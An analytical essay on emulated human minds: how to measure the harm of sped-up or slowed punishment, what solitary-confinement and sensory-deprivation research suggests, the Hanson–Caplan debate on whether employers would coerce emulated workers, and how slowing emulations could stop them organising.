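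Mogensen could answer that the brains are the same only in a description that leaves out timing, so the earlier reply still applies. That answer works against someone who infers from a timeless model of the brain that the pains are equal, but not against someone who just finds it obvious that they are. Neither side has much more to offer at that point. The person who finds it obvious still has to explain why speed makes no difference, while someone who counts clock time has to accept that the slower brain suffered twice as much from a matching series of events.

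Under special relativity, a brain on a very fast spaceship would run slowly as measured from Earth, and so would everything around it. Mogensen says that the length of a pain should be measured by an ideal clock travelling with the sufferer, so a year of pain on the ship is still a year. The same argument does not show that the bookkeeper's pain lasts a year, because a real clock beside the computer would show that one minute had passed, even though a clock in her simulated cell would show a year.

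Another objection is based on how processors work. On each tick of its clock, a chip's circuits switch, settle and wait for the next tick. Slowing a given chip's clock lengthens only the waits, and the circuits still switch as fast as before. If an emulation feels nothing during the waits, slowing it down is like adding short periods of dreamless sleep, which would not make its pain any worse.

This objection challenges the assumption that Simone's faster and slower lives contain different amounts of clock time spent in experience. Mogensen concedes in a note that someone might reject that assumption, but he could answer in two ways. First, consciousness might continue through the waits, as a liquid-crystal screen keeps showing one picture until the next replaces it. Second, even if the waits were empty, the fast and slow runs would be equally bad because they contained equal amounts of clock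 time in pain, which doesn't support the view that subjective time matters in itself. The objection also applies only to changes in the waits, whereas fitting the bookkeeper's year into a minute would need hardware that did the computation itself much faster.

Pauses pose a problem for the comparison with a screen, however. Suppose a controller runs the bookkeeper at human speed for one second, pauses her for 99 seconds, and repeats this until she has lived through a year of pain, which takes a century. It seems natural to say that she was in pain for one year in total, and that the computer was only storing numbers for the other 99. But if the controller shortens the bursts and pauses until the computer calculates a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity, waits 9.9 milliseconds, and calculates the next step, the computer is just running her at a speed factor of 0.01.

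If she is in pain during the short waits, it is hard to see why she would not be in pain during the long pauses, when the machine is in the same condition. A controller could then keep her in agony for a century by pausing her at a bad moment and keeping her in storage. Mogensen might say that an experience lasts for a moment after the last update and then fades, but fading is a change, and nothing changes in a paused emulation. If she feels nothing during the waits, running her slowly in this way adds nothing to her pain. This does not refute the claim that felt duration is unimportant, but it makes clock time look much less attractive as an alternative measure, at least for slow emulations.

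### A fast year and a slow century

The two ways of counting give very different results for punishments a controller might choose between. In each row below, the pain is equally intense throughout.

| Punishment | Speed factor | Subjective time | Clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of pain in a minute | 525,600 | 1 year | 1 minute |
| The same year spread over a century | 0.01 | 1 year | 100 years |
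| A century at a lower speed | 0.001 | about 5 weeks | 100 years |

If subjective time counts, a year of pain is equally bad whether it takes a minute or a century of clock time. If clock time counts, and the pain continues through any waits, spreading the year over a century makes it about 53 million times worse than running it in a minute. The two measures rank the punishments in opposite orders if the controller shortens the slow one by even a day of subjective time. In the last row of the table, the century contains only five weeks of subjective time. The fast year is then about ten times worse by subjective time, while the slow century is still about 53 million times worse by clock time.

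The amount of computing required depends on subjective time, so the slow five weeks would take only a tenth as much as the fast year, though a century of storage would cost extra. If the harm of pain depends on clock time, slowing down a mind that is already in pain is the cheapest way to do enormous harm.

These comparisons cover only the part of a person's welfare that depends on how life feels. A bookkeeper who returned after one minute would find her colleagues still at their desks, but if she returned after a century, everyone she had known at human speed would probably be dead. That is a strong reason to prefer the fast punishment, whether pain is measured in subjective or objective time.

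Someone who is unsure which view is right should still take the fast year seriously. The two views are the same for pain at human speed, so ordinary pain can serve as a common unit. A person who gave subjective time a 10% chance of being the right measure, and clock time 90%, would treat the bookkeeper's minute as being, on average, as bad as 36 or 37 days of ordinary pain. For slow punishments, even a person who gave subjective time 90% and clock time 10% would treat the year spread over a century as being as bad as nearly 11 ordinary years. Mogensen gives good reasons to be less confident in the principle, but they fall far short of justifying treating the fast year as a minor harm.

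### What the bookkeeper would be afraid of

How bad the punishment would be is a separate question from how much the bookkeeper would fear it. When her employer threatens her with a year of pain, she imagines 365 simulated mornings, each with more pain to come, and a year's worth of thoughts. Mogensen does not deny that she would live through all of this. His arguments might persuade her that the whole year would be no worse for her than a minute of pain, but she would still expect to wake up in the cell the next day.

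Lee cites some experiments in which people making choices about future pain gave it importance in proportion to its length. But people tend to judge a past pain by its worst moment and its ending, and to take little notice of how long it lasted. They sometimes even prefer a pain with an extra, milder stretch at the end to the same pain without it. So the length of the sentence might matter more to a bookkeeper facing her first threat than to one who remembers serving a year. These experiments involved people at ordinary speed, for whom clock time and subjective time are the same, so they cannot show which of the two an emulation would fear. Lee's choice between an ordinary hour and a double-speed hour addresses that question more directly, but it is a thought experiment, and Lee relies only on common sense to answer it.

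If she fears pain according to its subjective length, the threat could work even if clock time determines the harm. She would obey to avoid a year of pain that was only as bad as a minute. An employer who believed that only clock time mattered could therefore threaten her with the fast year, thinking it almost harmless, and she would have just as much reason to give in. With a slow century she would make the opposite mistake, expecting one year of pain and suffering the equivalent of a hundred.

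## What long isolation or pain would do to an emulated mind

The bookkeeper would live through a year's worth of thoughts however philosophers measure her punishment, and the year would change her. How much it changed her would depend on her surroundings, whether she got used to the punishment, and how long it lasted.

### Isolation from speed alone

Even if colleagues answered the bookkeeper in one second, she would wait six days for each reply and get at most sixty in the whole year. Watching the office through a camera would not help much, since a colleague's blink would last more than a day for her. At a speed factor of 1,000, she would wait about 17 minutes for a one-second reply, which is too slow for conversation but fast for letters. The overnight version of the sentence could be much less lonely if her employer let her write to people who were awake.

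In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, Luke Davies makes a similar point about a hypothetical pill that speeds up a prisoner's thinking. Nothing outside could keep up, so the prisoner would be shut in with their own thoughts, and Davies has a hard time seeing how that isn't torture. But the argument assumes that the prisoner's surroundings stay at ordinary speed. If a controller sped those up too, the prisoner would lack only the company of other people. Davies also expects a thousand years of simulated hard labour to cause severe psychological damage, but he offers no evidence and promises to change his mind if studies show otherwise.

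The bookkeeper might spend her year alone in a furnished virtual world, with books, weather and things to do, or in an empty room. The controller could also set every signal from her simulated senses to zero, so that she had nothing to see, hear or touch. Solitary confinement is the nearest human equivalent of the empty room, and the sensory deprivation experiments of the 1950s come closest to having no input at all. We can't learn much from either about the furnished world, which is probably the mildest of the three because only her need for company would go unmet.

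### What solitary confinement does to prisoners

Prisoners in solitary confinement spend 22 to 24 hours a day in a cell, with very little human contact. *Shedding Light on “the Hole”* (Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies of 382,440 prisoners, about 23% of whom had been in solitary. Across the five studies with usable symptom scores, isolated prisoners scored on average 0.45 standard deviations worse than others. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average isolated prisoner had worse symptoms than about two-thirds of the comparison group. A statistical test suggested some publication bias, though it would take an estimated 820 negative studies to cancel the result.

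The figures for self-harm are more alarming. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* (Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 134,188 people in New York City's jails, in which the odds of self-harm were about ten times as high for people who had been in disciplinary confinement. In Louisiana, the odds were about twice as high for prisoners isolated as a punishment as for prisoners isolated for other reasons. Both Louisiana groups were isolated, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps the punishment, the conditions, or the kind of person who gets punished.

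*Association of Restrictive Housing During Incarceration With Mortality After Release* (Brinkley-Rubinstein, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2019) followed 229,274 people released from North Carolina prisons. Those who had spent time in solitary were 24% more likely to die within a year of release, and 78% more likely to die by suicide. Suicide was rare in both groups, with about 48 suicides per 100,000 people per year among those who had been isolated and 36 among the others, before adjustment. Longer isolation made little difference to the suicide risk, which was 72% higher for people isolated for up to 14 days and 81% higher for those isolated for longer, though both estimates are very uncertain.

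It is hard to tell how much of this harm isolation causes, because prisons do not choose people for solitary at random. In North Carolina, 10.2% of prison terms that included solitary also included mental health treatment, compared with 2.3% of terms without solitary, and violent convictions were nearly twice as common. Giguère and colleagues found that mental illness raised a prisoner's odds of disciplinary confinement by 23%. Brinkley-Rubinstein and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure, but prison records may not show who was already close to a mental breakdown.

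One way round this is to compare people with themselves. Wright, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Solitary Confinement and the Well-Being of People in Prison*, interviewed 122 isolated men and 204 others in Arizona at three points. The isolated men's well-being got slightly worse. The gap between the groups was also small, and it shrank considerably once the researchers adjusted for personality, coping and experiences in prison. Siennick, Clayton and colleagues (2023), in *A within-person test of the impact of extended solitary confinement*, tracked 843 men in Florida and found that their functioning improved during long stays in solitary. The men also received more mental health care there, which might explain the improvement. An employer who isolated the bookkeeper would presumably not provide that care.

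### The Colorado study and its critics

The most disputed evidence that solitary confinement does little harm is *One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation* (O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues, 2010). The researchers tested five groups of male prisoners about every three months for a year. Two groups were in solitary, one of men with mental illness and one of men without. Two matching groups were in ordinary prisons, and the fifth was in a psychiatric prison. The researchers expected the isolated men to deteriorate, but all five groups improved early on and then stayed fairly stable.

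The psychiatrist Stuart Grassian objected that the results relied on questionnaires in which prisoners rated their own symptoms, and that prisoners have good reasons to hide weakness. *"Fatal Flaws" in the Colorado Solitary Confinement Study* (Grassian, 2010) cites the prison system's own records of psychiatric crises, which showed 37 episodes among 59 mentally ill men in solitary but only three among 33 mentally ill men in ordinary prisons.

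O'Keefe replied in the National Institute of Justice's *Reflections on Colorado's Administrative Segregation Study* (2017) that the prisoners had reported plenty of distress. The crisis count included some episodes in which a clinician had only mentioned past hallucinations, and one man with a long history of self-harm accounted for many of the crises. About twice as many men had crises in the psychiatric prison as in the mentally ill group in solitary, but this doesn't mean psychiatric prisons are twice as harmful. These are fair points about the crisis records, but they don't show that the questionnaires were reliable. Grassian had suggested checking whether each man in crisis reported distress on his questionnaire at the time, which would have been a good test.

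The study also largely missed the beginning of isolation, because the men had already spent an average of 30 days in segregation before their first test. Solitary confinement in Colorado was also far less bare than an empty room, since prisoners took part in cognitive behavioural programmes and could earn televisions and more family visits. O'Keefe warns against applying the results to harsher systems.

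The studies suggest that solitary confinement is likely to cause moderate harm, and much worse harm to some people. They do not support the claim that a year alone destroys nearly everyone, but almost all of the prisoners had more company and stimulation than a controller would have to give an emulated mind.

### Living with almost nothing to see or hear

In the 1950s, psychologists at McGill University in Montreal paid students $20 a day to lie on a comfortable bed and do nothing. Doane (1955) reports in *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* that the students wore masks that let in light but no shapes, along with gloves and cardboard cuffs that limited touch, while fans drowned out most other sounds. Nine of Doane's 13 main subjects had visual hallucinations, which began on average about 31 hours in. The hallucinations often started with lights or wallpaper-like patterns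 and sometimes developed into whole scenes. According to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, one student saw squirrels marching across the snow with sacks on their backs.

When the masks came off, walls seemed to shimmer and objects seemed to move, but most of this passed within 20 minutes. *Time* reported that headaches and difficulty studying sometimes lasted a day. Loneliness was probably not the main cause of the hallucinations. Doane gave masks to four other students who were free to walk around, talk and listen to the radio, and two of them also hallucinated, one while walking outside.

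The US Army later paid for a larger experiment with better controls. Myers, Murphy and colleagues (1966), in *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, asked soldiers to volunteer for four days in a dark, quiet cubicle, then chose 176 of them at random to go in. An equal number lived almost normally. More than a third of the men in the cubicles asked to leave early. The isolated men became more and more restless, lost track of time and did worse on complicated mental tasks but better on simple ones. They also saw things, but the control group reported equally frequent and vivid images after only a short time in the dark.

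Volunteers' expectations may have exaggerated the effects of deprivation in some of these experiments. A 1964 paper by Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe described how things other than deprivation, such as giving a volunteer a "panic button", contributed to its apparent effects. Mind Hacks' *Hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009) notes that a much later study also used a panic button. But the button also gave volunteers a way out, while the bookkeeper would have none and would know that someone was trying to hurt her.

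None of these volunteers had all their senses cut off. The McGill students still felt the bed under them, and they had meals, toilet trips and a cigarette after eating. Cutting off all of an emulation's sensory signals would be more like amputating the whole body. Doane cites a collection of 1,576 amputations in which nearly 93% of patients still felt the missing limb. The psychologist Donald Hebb suggested that phantom pain might arise because parts of the brain become overactive when they lose their normal input. If Hebb was right, an emulation without a simulated body might be in pain even if nobody had switched on a pain signal.

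### What an emulation would keep and what it could lose

A faithful emulation would need company and stimulation for the same reasons the original person did. Its brain model would have the circuits that make loneliness and boredom unpleasant, and removing them would change the person. The emulation would presumably need sleep too, unless someone found a way to replace whatever sleep does for a brain.

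Hunger, illness and injury are different, because they come largely from the rest of the body, which the controller can simulate as healthy. They add to a biological prisoner's suffering but also limit it, because a jailer who starves or beats someone for long enough will kill them. An emulation can survive the same treatment indefinitely if the controller leaves out the damage. It also cannot die unless someone stops running it. Hanson expects that emulations will usually have a right to suicide, but a thief or a secretive employer could ignore it.

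The studies of death after release are therefore a poor guide to what would happen to the bookkeeper. Some of those deaths were overdoses and homicides, which depend on drugs and violence outside prison, and an emulation could return to work without encountering either. The symptom scores are more relevant, although noise, poor medical care and bad treatment by staff may also have contributed to them.

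### How far the human evidence reaches

The army volunteers spent up to four days in their cubicles, and the longest stay Doane lists for a McGill subject was 135 hours, less than six days. The Colorado tests covered a year. Some prisoners have been isolated for much longer. Brinkley-Rubinstein and colleagues cite reports from 25 American prison systems that held more than 3,500 people in solitary for over three years, two-thirds of them for over six. *Testimony of Craig Haney* describes his assessments of about 1,000 isolated prisoners, most of whom had been isolated for years and even decades.

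A year is therefore within the range of human experience, at least for isolation in an empty room, and a few decades are at its edge. No human brain has worked for much longer than 120 years, so nobody knows how one would cope with centuries of isolation, or even with centuries in good company.

Extending the trends from existing studies quickly gives absurd results. In the Louisiana survey, each 90-day stay in disciplinary confinement raised the odds of later self-harm by about 3%. Compounded over a year, that is a believable increase of roughly 13%, but over a century it would multiply the odds by more than 160,000. The century figure isn't credible, but there is no evidence to support a better estimate.

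A controller could get the evidence by running several copies of the bookkeeper for different lengths of time and comparing their states afterwards. This would avoid the selection problem in the prison studies, since the copies would start out identical, but it would mean punishing all of them.

### Whether she would get used to it

Anders Sandberg, replying to Davies, argued that people adapt to long sentences and are more resilient than we tend to think. Some prison evidence fits this. In a Canadian study described by Luigi and colleagues, the mental health of isolated prisoners improved overall in two months. In a Danish study, however, isolated prisoners stayed depressed for up to three months while non-isolated prisoners recovered. The early improvement in Colorado is weak evidence of adaptation to solitary, because it happened in every group. The isolated men had just been through disciplinary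 hearings, and they might have felt better after a few months wherever they were.

Apparent adaptation to isolation can be a kind of damage. The University of Rhode Island's *Refining the solitary confinement reform debate* (2025) reports that some prisoners wanted more isolation because they could no longer handle being around other people. By the end of her year, the bookkeeper might be calmer in her room and dread leaving it.

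The evidence on pain is mixed too. People who receive the same painful heat in a laboratory day after day often come to rate it as less painful. But chronic pain from injury or disease can last for decades without fading, and repeated pain signals can make the nervous system more sensitive, so that things that didn't hurt before start to hurt. People with chronic pain sometimes manage to live well with the help of work, friends and treatment, none of which the bookkeeper would have in her cell.

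The total suffering in a very long sentence depends heavily on whether suffering fades away completely or settles at a lower level. If it fell steadily to half its original level over three months and then stayed there, a thousand-year sentence would still contain about as much suffering as 500 years at the original level. If it instead kept halving every three months, the total would stay below about four and a half months at the original level, however long the sentence. The Colorado scores levelled off, which looks more like the first pattern, but that study measured symptoms for only one year, in prisoners with televisions.

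A controller could try to prevent the bookkeeper from adapting by strengthening the pain signal as she got used to it, or by varying the pain unpredictably. It could also reload her from the same backup every morning, so that she repeated the first day of her punishment. But then she would never remember more than a day of it, and no one would experience a long sentence.

### A punished worker who cannot work

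If the employer wants the bookkeeper back at her desk, a year of punishment is a risky way to get her there. She would return to a half-finished ledger that her colleagues had been discussing a minute ago and she had last seen a year ago. That would be annoying but fixable. Psychological damage might not be. Giguère and colleagues describe a Danish study of 36,360 prisoners in which those who had been in disciplinary confinement were more likely to receive mental health care over the following three years than those who had received milder penalties or none. Luigi and colleagues also cite studies in which solitary failed to reduce misconduct in prison or even increased it. The bookkeeper might come back both less able to do the accounts and less willing to follow orders. (Whether the threat of pain could make her work harder in the first place is a separate question.)

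A long enough sentence might make her useless as a worker even if it caused no psychological injury. Hanson argues that brains, like other complex systems that adapt, become inflexible as they adjust to particular surroundings. He concludes that within a few subjective centuries an emulation could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire. This is an argument by analogy, and nobody has been able to test it on a mind that old. If it is right, years in a cell would count too, and they might be worse than years at work because she would be adapting to the cell. After two centuries alone, she might have little chance of learning a new accounting system.

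An emulated mind that became too inflexible to be worth employing might still be able to suffer. A controller with no use for its work could keep punishing it long afterward.

An employer who needs a working bookkeeper could instead load her from a backup made before the punishment. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, so she would lose almost none of her earlier memories. She would return at 9:01 with her skills intact and the argument fresh in her mind, but with no memory of the year. The copy that had lived through it would be paused, deleted or still in the cell.

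The employer might prefer to keep her memory of the punishment and remove only the damage. Hanson assumes such editing would mostly be impossible, because people would learn to copy brains long before they understood them well enough to rearrange them. The employer would then have to choose between a bookkeeper who remembered the punishment but might be unable to work, and one who could work but had never been punished.

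## Whether the threat of pain would make emulated workers more productive

The bookkeeper's employer would be better off if she never refused. A threat costs almost nothing to make, and if it gets her to work harder, the employer doesn't have to pay for a year of punishment or deal with its effects on her. In 2016 Hanson and his colleague Bryan Caplan, also an economist, debated on their blogs whether employers would run emulated workforces this way. Hanson thought slavery was possible but saw no good reason to expect it for most emulations. Caplan expected a large majority to be "effectively slaves with little human personality".

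### Caplan's argument

Caplan argues that humans feel sympathy mainly because it helps them cooperate with each other, and that they feel much less of it for other animals. He concludes that most people would not see emulations as human, and that their laws would not treat emulations as human either. In *Robin's Turing Test*, he predicts that people would treat emulations worse than animals, closer to the way they treat video-game characters.

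Caplan expects emulations not to be conscious. If he is right, torturing one would cause no suffering, and a world of enslaved emulations would be a great outcome because it would make humans extremely rich. If he is wrong, that world would be horrifying. Threats would work in either case, so the economics would be the same.

The people who make the first emulations will also decide whose brains to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in. Caplan thinks they will do whatever is most profitable if neither law nor conscience stops them. They would choose docile people, because frightening a rebellious slave into obedience takes resources. Slave owners used to send rebels to "breakers". This is in slight tension with the rest of the argument, since more docile workers need less threatening.

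Caplan's most original point is that employers could measure how much an emulated worker is able to do. Slave owners often gave rewards as well as beatings, and Caplan thinks their selfish reason was that they did not know how much each slave could do. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill 90% of the workforce. With emulations, the employer could make a few dozen copies of a bookkeeper, give them life-or-death incentives, and see how many ledgers they finished. It could then demand the same from every other copy and threaten horrible pain for anything less. Every copy could meet the target, so the employer would punish only shirkers, and there would be few of them if the threat worked.

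Caplan doubts that any of this would change later. Treating emulations well would cost more as their number grew, and workers chosen for docility would be unlikely to rebel.

### How far history and personality help Hanson

Hanson replied in *The Future of Slavery* that slaves have usually been a minority even where slavery was common. He put them at about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South, and at 0.3% of the world today. His figure for the American South is too low. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, notes that slaves made up at least 25% of the population in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina. Slavery is also just one kind of forced labour. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, include serfdom and similar arrangements, and conclude that force or the threat of it lay behind most labour transactions for most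 of human history.

History is a poor guide because emulations can be copied, which removes the old limit on the supply of slaves. Armies captured most slaves in war, and slave populations usually shrank until the next war. Hanson concedes that if slavery were legal and someone enslaved even one productive emulation, its copies could fill every job that suited slaves. The number of slaves would then depend on the number of those jobs.

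Hanson has a better reply on sympathy. He argues that because the first scans would destroy the brain, people would volunteer only if they expected decent treatment, and anyone who could not find volunteers would have to kill people to get started (*Caplan Debate Status*). That is a good reason to think the first emulations would have some protection. But a thief, or a government a century later, could ignore what the volunteers expected, and Hanson admits that attitudes to slavery might change. Caplan is right that the people who control the hardware could enslave emulations if the law allowed it or could not be enforced against them.

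Hanson has the stronger case on docility. He compared it with standard personality measures and found that passive people tend to be neurotic, which makes them less productive, and somewhat more agreeable, which helps in most jobs. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he adds that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and that none of the dozens of articles he read on productivity suggested that robot-like workers or tortured slaves did best in modern jobs. Caplan's only evidence for the other side is the savings on breakers. Docility can also let errors through, since a bookkeeper who never questioned orders wouldn't tell her employer when one contained a mistake.

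### What an employer can see

Hanson's main reply is that pain works badly in complex jobs. *Oarsman Pay Parable* uses a galley to explain part of the reason. If the boss can watch each rower, he can whip whoever slacks. If he can see only the ship's speed, he has to punish the whole crew or nobody. If he learns only when the ship arrived, rowing harder barely changes anyone's chance of a whipping, because arrival time depends so much on weather and luck.

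Dari-Mattiacci, in *Slavery and Freedom*, uses a model of Roman slavery to work out what such errors cost the master. A simple version shows the mechanism. Suppose working hard costs the bookkeeper c, and her employer inflicts a punishment of severity p whenever she seems to have shirked. She seems to have shirked with probability s if she really did, and with probability f if she did not. She will work hard only if

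(s − f) × p > c.

If s is 0.9 and f is 0.1, the punishment has to be worse than 1.25c, and an honest worker suffers it one time in ten. If the employer can hardly tell the difference, with s at 0.55 and f at 0.45, it has to be worse than 10c, and an honest worker suffers it nearly half the time. If s and f are equal, no punishment is severe enough.

Frequent and severe beatings were expensive for a Roman master because they damaged a slave he had paid for and perhaps trained. Dari-Mattiacci argues that this is why masters used rewards for slaves who did complicated work. But the controller of an emulation can load an undamaged backup, so on this model employers could use pain in many jobs where Roman masters found it too wasteful. This argument supports Caplan's conclusion better than his own argument about copies does, because it holds even if the employer often punishes the wrong workers.

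Hanson answers the argument about copies by distinguishing what a worker can generally do from what she should have done today. An employer could learn from a few dozen copies how fast the bookkeeper can work, but not whether she should have noticed that one customer's payments looked odd. To get her to notice and act on such things, the employer has to let her benefit from knowing more than it does. Economists call this benefit an information rent.

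An employer could go further than Caplan suggests. It could copy the bookkeeper just before she opened a particular ledger, give the copy strong incentives, and compare their work on the same accounts. But the copy would need as much hardware as she did and would itself produce the finished accounts, so the method makes sense only as an occasional check. Checking one ledger in a hundred would add about 1% to the cost, and if the punishment were severe enough, even such rare checks might deter laziness. They would be less effective against sabotage, because a resentful copy would have the same reasons to hide the damage. Copies therefore help Caplan's case for work that someone can check promptly, but much less for work that depends on judgement.

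### Effort and care

Even an employer who could see everything workers did might not want to frighten those whose work needs care, such as bookkeepers. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, distinguishes work that mostly needs effort from work that mostly needs care. The threat of pain increases effort, but it also makes people anxious and therefore careless. Profit-seeking masters would therefore use pain and close supervision in mines and fields, and rewards for work that was easy to spoil.

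Fenoaltea's historical examples fit this reasonably well. In the silver mines of Potosí, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while free men did the skilled work at the seam. Slaves who mined in the Colombian Chocó often gained their freedom, but they worked loose deposits, which took more care than effort. The value of what a worker could damage also varied. In the American South, the animals, tools, buildings and other property that a careless slave could damage were worth about $200 per slave, a quarter of the average slave's price. A Roman slave could tend a vineyard that had cost about five times his own price to plant and improve. In *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire* (2001), Temin similarly argues that by freeing slaves frequently, Roman owners gave the others a reason to cooperate.

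Hanson makes the same point about modern work, arguing that stress makes it harder to think clearly and that an angry worker can do damage nobody will trace. In a reply to Hanson, Caplan objects that research on motivation mostly studies people who can quit, and that terror works even for complex tasks when they can't. His example is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked under threat of death and reached their goal quickly. But they also had large rewards to hope for and stolen American designs to work from, so it is hard to say how much the fear contributed. The example shows that terrified people can do difficult science, but not that they do it better than well-paid people.

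There is also some evidence against Fenoaltea's mechanism. Brown University's *The Effort Puzzle* describes research in which people worked more efficiently when rewards were larger and more cautiously when penalties for bad performance were larger. A bookkeeper who was afraid of mistakes might check every entry three times, which would make her slow but not careless. However, penalties in an experiment are much milder than torture, and mild fear could sharpen her attention even if extreme fear would destroy it.

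### Workers with nowhere else to go

Some economists explain the use of pain by looking at the worker's alternatives. Chwe (1990), in *Why Were Workers Whipped?*, showed that threatening pain can be rational and that employers inflict it on people whose alternatives are bad. An employer cannot fine someone who has no money, so only pain can make failure worse for her than earning nothing. But a worker who is free to refuse the job will accept that risk only if

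a × u₁ + (1 − a) × u₀ − c(a) ≥ U,

where a is her chance of success, which rises with effort, u₁ and u₀ are her payoffs after success and failure, c(a) is the cost of the effort, and U is her best alternative. The lower U is, the further below zero the employer can push u₀. Chwe uses the model to explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat child labourers and not adults.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky change one assumption. Chwe's employer has to take the worker's alternatives as given, whereas theirs can make them worse, for instance by hiring guards or confiscating identity papers. The employer chooses an amount of coercion g, which lowers the worker's payoff from refusing to U − g and costs the employer ηχ(g). Here χ is a cost that rises faster and faster with g, and η is larger where law or technology makes coercion difficult. The employer does best when

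η × χ′(g) = a.

The left side is the cost of one more unit of coercion. The right side is the expected saving, since the employer can pay one unit less each time the worker succeeds, which happens with probability a. Employers who want more effort therefore use more coercion, and cheaper coercion leads to more effort. Better alternatives for the worker reduce both coercion and effort. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that coercion always lowers the combined welfare of employer and worker, even when it raises output, because the worker loses more than the employer gains.

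Their basic model treats inflicting pain as free, so cheaper computing would not change it. The important quantity for emulations is η. A bookkeeper who runs on her employer's hardware cannot escape, and unless the law protects her, η may be close to zero. As η approaches zero, the employer pushes her effort towards its maximum, beyond the point where the extra output is worth the burden on her. This is close to what Caplan predicts.

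In the model, employers also coerce productive workers harder, which gives workers a reason to be less useful. A worker who expects coercion will learn less about her employer's particular business and may even sabotage its equipment. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this could explain Fenoaltea's pattern without appealing to anxiety. It is a smaller obstacle for emulations, because an employer could train one willing bookkeeper, save her, and start threatening the copies afterwards, but the copies would still have to keep learning about new customers and new rules.

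### Which jobs would reward coercion

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose an hour of an emulation's work is worth

100 × e^w × k^(1 − w)

dollars, where e is effort, k is care, and w is the weight of effort in the job. An ordinary paid worker has e = k = 1 and produces $100 an hour. Hardware costs $80 and she receives the other $20, so competition leaves her employer no profit. The threat of pain raises her effort by 30% and lowers her care by 40%, and the employer stops paying her the $20.

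An hour of punishment takes the same hardware as an hour of work, so it also costs $80. Punishing a worker for 15 minutes per hour worked would cost $20. The table shows the employer's hourly profit from coercion at three levels of punishment.

| Job | Weight of effort (w) | Output under threat | 45 minutes of punishment per hour worked | 15 minutes | Almost none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 0.9 | $120 | −$20 | $20 | $40 |
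| Bookkeeping | 0.5 | $88 | −$52 | −$12 | $8 |
| Design | 0.1 | $65 | −$75 | −$35 | −$15 |

Coercing transcribers is profitable if the punishment costs less than about $40 per hour worked. For bookkeepers the limit is about $8. Fear makes them less productive, but the employer saves more in pay than it loses in output. Coercing designers is never profitable, even if punishment is free. With free punishment, coercion is profitable only in jobs where effort has a weight above about 0.37.

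The cost of punishment could get very close to zero in practice. If the threat worked, the employer would seldom carry it out. It could also punish one bookkeeper for a year and then make 10,000 copies of her, each with a vivid memory of it. If each copy worked for a year, the punishment would cost the equivalent of about 53 minutes of hardware per worker. (The copies would also share whatever psychological damage she had suffered.)

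The result for designers depends on how much fear reduces the care they take. If their care fell by only 10%, their output would be about $93 and enslaving them would bring in $13 an hour. Nobody knows the actual reduction, and Hanson and Caplan disagree largely because of it. The historical evidence favours Hanson, but only moderately, because few employers have ever had such complete power over a skilled worker.

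### What low wages leave for an owner

Low wages also seem to give emulations some protection because, as Hanson argues, an owner would save little by not paying them. Fenoaltea similarly argues in a note that owning workers is pointless when labour is so plentiful that they produce no more than they need to live on. A reader of *The Future of Slavery* commented that if emulations earn only 0.1% more than subsistence, an owner who spends 0.1% of their cost on monitoring has used up the entire gain.

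The strength of this argument depends on how close wages are to subsistence. In the example above, the employer gains the pay it saves, plus or minus the change in output, minus the cost of punishment. If hardware cost $95 and pay were only $5, enslaving the bookkeeper would lose $7 an hour even with free punishment, and the dividing line would rise to a weight of about 0.59 on effort. Hanson allows wages of up to about four times the cost of hardware. At that upper limit, hardware would cost $25 and pay would be $75, and enslaving even the designer would bring in $40 an hour. Some of that pay might cover things an owner would have to provide anyway, such as training, so the true gain would be smaller, though still hard to call small.

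Low wages also fail to protect the transcribers. Fear makes them produce $20 more an hour, which the owner would keep even if free transcribers earned only enough to pay for their hardware. Competition makes this worse, because firms that used threats could undercut firms that did not, driving down the price of transcription until free workers could no longer cover their running costs. Near-subsistence wages protect emulations only in jobs where fear lowers output, and the protection there is strong because even a small loss of output would eliminate the owner's profit.

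An employer who needed transcribers would have alternatives to torture. A commenter on *Oarsman Pay Parable* asks why anyone would torture emulations when they could copy whichever one already did the job best. Copies of one person who liked transcribing and was good at it could fill every position, with no need for monitoring and no risk of sabotage. Hanson also expects automation to keep advancing, and repetitive, easily measured work is often the easiest to hand over to ordinary software, which works without wages or threats.

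## Slowing emulations so that they have no time to organize

If an employer could easily coerce its workers, they would have good reason to resist together, by striking or going to court. Both take time, and the controller decides how much time the workers have.

### Slowing, pausing and deletion

Slowing an emulation means lowering its speed factor while it keeps running. The emulation still thinks, works and talks, but it experiences less time in each clock hour. Pausing stops it completely until the controller resumes it. Deletion erases its saved state, so nobody can restore it unless another copy exists.

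Extreme slowing is very close to pausing. At a ten-billionth of human speed, an emulation would live through about three seconds in a thousand years. AI Impacts writes that at such speeds "immortality looks a lot like dying." But a controller with something to hide might prefer moderate slowing to a pause, because a slowed worker would still answer letters eventually and could truthfully tell a visitor that nobody had hurt her or forbidden her to speak.

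### A week that lasts ten minutes

Suppose the workers run at a speed factor of 0.001 and their supervisor at 1,000. In one calendar week, the workers experience about 10 minutes, while the supervisor experiences 7,000 days, or about 19 years.

| Event | Worker at 0.001 | Person at human speed | Supervisor at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week of clock time | 10 minutes | 1 week | 19 years |
| A 30-day deadline | 43 minutes | 30 days | 82 years |
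| A worker's four-second sentence | 4 seconds | 67 minutes | 46 days |

If the employer publishes a new contract and allows 30 days for objections, a worker slowed by a factor of 1,000 experiences that period as 43 minutes. If she spends half an hour reading the contract, she has 13 minutes left to find her colleagues, argue and vote. A one-day ballot lasts 86 seconds for her, so she could miss it while adding up a column of figures.

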